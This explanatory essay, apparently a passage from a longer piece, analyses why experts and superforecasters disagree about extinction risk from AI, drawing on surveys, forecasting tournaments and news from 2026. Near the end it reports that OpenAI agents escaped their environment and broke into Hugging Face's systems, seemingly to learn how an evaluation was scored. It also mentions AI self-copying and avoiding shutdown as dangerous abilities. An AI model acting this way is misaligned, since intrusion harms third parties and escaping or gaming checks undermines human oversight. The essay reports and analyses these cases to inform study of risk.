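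The graduates weren't experts, however. Most of the tournament's experts had thought about the subject for years, which should make them less sensitive to wording. But even a much smaller effect would matter. If the format changed experts' answers by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the graduates' factor, an estimate of 3% would become 1 in 20,000.

One critic argues that the experts were anchored too, by the tournament's background notes. These listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and the experts' median was close to that, at 3%. The argument is plausible but weak, because the superforecasters had the same notes and their median was 0.38%. A participant who had put the risk at 22% suspected that the list instead kept estimates down, because people hesitated to go above its highest figures for fear of looking extreme.

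A survey's questions can also affect who answers it. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts' invitation was vague, but sceptics could still drop out once they saw the questions.

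In mid-2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers which one thing about AI worried them most, without mentioning extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and criticises earlier surveys for requiring probabilities that hide how uncertain scientists are.

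This doesn't contradict the 5% median, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and misinformation is certain may well name misinformation. Another 4% of the answers concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want and whether they can stop it if it doesn't. The team cautions in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% is not the full story. An open question favours whatever comes to mind first, while a question about extinction makes people think about extinction, so neither gives a neutral measure of concern.

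### Months of argument, little movement

The tournament's participants spent four months discussing their forecasts in teams and had a financial incentive to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. Hadshar and the institute noted in a separate analysis that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

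Some participants blamed a lack of effort. One recalled people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. So in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more intensive project, which it describes in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed, and asked them to work out why. These are the group medians, with existential catastrophe defined as extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years:

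| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but the sceptics had little to do with even this change. Six members of the group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

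The institute tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that people hadn't understood each other or hadn't tried hard enough. The evidence was moderately against this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The groups' different expectations about what would happen by 2030 explained very little of their disagreement. The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

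This figure is less surprising than it sounds. A Bayesian expects her belief to stay the same on average after new evidence, so each side expects no change in its own average belief. As long as the sceptics remain the less worried side, learning whether METR finds such abilities can narrow the average gap between the two sides only if they disagree about how likely that finding is. The institute similarly argues that if one question could be expected to settle most of the argument, the two sides would already disagree less.

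Measuring changes in percentage points also understates how much a sceptic has learned. A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 1% has raised her estimate tenfold but narrowed the gap by less than one point.

Different long-term expectations explained much more. Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute about this century is therefore about how quickly power would pass to AI.

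The institute also found support for the last explanation, that the groups see the world differently. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the observation that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both sides had a base rate, but they took it from different sets of cases. The concerned were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

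These people may have revised their beliefs too slowly. An argument that somebody has already heard gives her no new evidence, so keeping the same view after eighty hours of familiar arguments may be correct. But she has also learned that intelligent people who understand her reasons still disagree with her. If the groups had considered each other equally reliable and split the difference in log odds, everyone would have ended up near 2%. They stayed far apart, so either they underreacted or each group thought its own judgement was much better on this subject. Neither group could prove the other wrong, because there were no scored forecasts of extinction.

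### Naming the evidence in advance

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method based on the idea that people who can't agree on a probability may still be able to say what would change their minds. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. For each event, the interviewer could then ask what further events would matter if it happened, and the answers formed the branches of a tree.

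The team wrote 75 precise questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen. From these answers, the team calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A question scores low if the event would transform the forecaster's view but almost certainly won't happen.

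In an example from the adversarial collaboration, a worried researcher gives existential catastrophe a 25% chance. An event with a 20% chance of happening would lower her estimate to 6%, and if it doesn't happen, her estimate will rise to 30%. (Weighted by probability, these average about 25%, as they must.) Learning whether the event happens is only about 5% as informative as learning from an oracle whether the catastrophe will occur, but this question was among the better ones that participants found.

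Questions from the trees were much more informative than popular ones on forecasting websites, and those that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative. The superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. The experts cared more about whether researchers had aligned advanced AI with human goals.

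The sample was only eight people, who had to make quick guesses about very unlikely events. Their future beliefs may also differ from what they predict. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study changed their beliefs more after bad news than they had predicted. Still, a written prediction makes it possible to notice the difference.

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a median probability of 13%. They put extinction from AI at about 0.2%, rising to 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. By these figures, somebody who now gives AGI by 2070 an 80% chance should put extinction at about 0.8%. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from many people. Faster progress should therefore have roughly quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, but still left it well below the experts' 3%.

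Forecasts of smaller harms will be easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that losses from cybercrime by 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. The actual losses will be known within a few years, but an accurate forecast of them doesn't guarantee that the same expert is right about extinction.

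### Familiarity and concern

Sceptical researchers may not have encountered the arguments for catastrophic risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of AI safety and their attitudes to it. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of this idea or knew only its name.

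Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people can switch off if something goes wrong. Others expected advanced AI to act as an agent that resists control. Almost all safety researchers rejected the claim that we can always switch AI off. Their average rating was 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, compared with 2.9 among academics.

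The correlation between familiarity and concern has at least three possible explanations. Learning the arguments may make people worried, people who are already worried may read more about the subject, or some people may work in a community where everyone uses the terms and shares the concern. Knowing more of a field's terms does not show that its claims are true, since astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do.

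A small group can produce the whole correlation between knowing a term and being worried. Suppose a survey covers ten safety researchers and a hundred other experts. All the safety researchers know the term and are worried. Thirty of the other experts know it, and half of the other experts are worried, whether or not they know it. Across the survey, 25 of the 40 people who know the term are worried (63%), compared with 35 of the 70 who don't (50%), even though knowing it made no difference among the other experts. Field's sample had a similar share of safety researchers, about 9%, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Only about 10% of the people he contacted replied.

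The 2023 collaboration is better evidence on whether sceptics are unworried because they don't know the arguments. Its sceptics had studied the arguments and could explain them, yet they hardly changed their minds. They were mostly superforecasters, so the result may not apply to machine-learning researchers who have never heard the arguments, but it shows that knowing the arguments is not enough to make everyone worried.

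Researchers who are unfamiliar with the topic can still care about it. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They may think the risk is smaller than its loudest advocates claim but still worth working on.

### How both sides could be biased

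Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, explain how biases could affect judgements about AI. Availability bias can distort estimates of risk in either direction. People have no memory of an event that wiped out humanity, so they may underestimate the chance of one, but they may overestimate it if they have just watched a film about killer robots. Repeating a claim can also persuade people of it, whether the claim is that AI will destroy us or that a company has thoroughly tested its products.

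The paper is a literature review that suggests experiments to test many of its predictions. If a bias could make estimates either too high or too low, we can't infer from it which error a particular researcher has made, so neither side can use it to dismiss the other.

Sceptics' arguments are weakest where they rely on the lack of a precedent. AI has never come close to killing everyone, but worried researchers didn't expect the systems of 2010 or 2020 to do so, because those systems were too weak. The safe record is almost equally likely on both views, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Assuming that the world changes slowly usually works, but it is partly why forecasters underestimated progress in AI.

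Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk can make a different mistake, overestimating the likelihood of detailed scenarios. A scenario with named companies, dates and a plausible sequence of events is easier to picture than a general warning, but every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. People who spend their careers discussing such scenarios recall them easily, which makes them particularly prone to availability bias, the tendency to judge an event as more likely when it comes to mind easily.

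Selection probably matters as well. If new graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction range from 0.1% to 30%, and only those who say at least 10% choose careers in AI safety, a later survey of AI safety researchers will find high estimates even if they learned nothing from the work. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long taken extinction risks seriously. The concerned group in the 2023 collaboration was recruited through referrals from that community and from staff of the project's funder.

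Agreement among AI safety researchers that the risk is high is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random, because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to become safety researchers. They may still be right, just as doctors who study a disease because they think it is dangerous sometimes have good reasons for thinking so. Selection also affects the researchers who build AI, since those who think it likely to kill everyone might refuse to help, leaving more sceptics in the group.

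### News and evidence in 2026

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of its race towards superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). Other prominent researchers soon supported the warning. Paul Christiano, who had co-written an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, said he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or higher, which he called "ridiculously high" (The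 Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

These statements don't show whether anyone overreacted, because Christiano put no numbers on the change he described and the others gave no earlier estimates to compare with their figures. The median among worried experts in the 2023 collaboration was already at least 20%, so 10% was not a new figure for that group, although 10% within ten years is a much stronger claim than 10% by 2100.

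A resignation is mainly evidence of what one person thinks, though it could still be informative because staff at AI companies see models that outsiders don't. There was more direct evidence that July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some of its development of new models (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

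There were reasons to react to this incident beyond its being in the news. The sceptics of 2023 had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would. One of the conditional-tree questions was whether, by 2050, developers would have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI system that had sought power, for example by hacking or infiltrating important systems. The July incident resembles this, though it may not meet the exact conditions.

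Its strength as evidence is debatable. METR investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how an evaluation was scored. This fits the view that AI will pursue its goals at other people's expense, but also the view that companies can fix such behaviour with better training and security. If the incident was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, people should have revised as follows:

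| Before the incident | After it |
|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.36% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 20% | 43% |

The same evidence hardly changes the sceptic's estimate of the risk but more than doubles one that was already alarming. So it could be reasonable for a worried researcher to issue a dramatic public warning and for a sceptic to say nothing.

The number of warnings is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone had heard about the same incident and many had heard each other's warnings. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this was mostly because people would assume their peers had learned something new, which is sensible only if the peers have evidence of their own.

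Concern about the pace of AI was also widespread before September. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The resignation therefore seems a better explanation for why several researchers spoke out in the same week than for why they were worried.

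One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that the speed of progress surprised her every few months, "no matter how often I update my predictions". Repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that she has been underreacting to news about progress. They are weaker evidence about how people judge risk, since both sides in 2023 already expected very powerful AI by 2100. Faster progress mainly brings the danger sooner and leaves less time to prepare, which matters a lot to anyone who thinks preparation would help.

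In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This result can't show that researchers had changed their minds unless a similar group had been asked the same question earlier. It also doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because people with very different estimates can favour caution.

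One of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Even the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, if spread evenly over the years, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 400 times an American's yearly risk of dying in a flood. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, experts and superforecasters both gave the largest share to AI. MIT Sloan reports that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, put catastrophic AI risks far above the levels that safety standards usually tolerate. A majority in favour of slowing down could therefore include many researchers who think AI will probably not cause a catastrophe.
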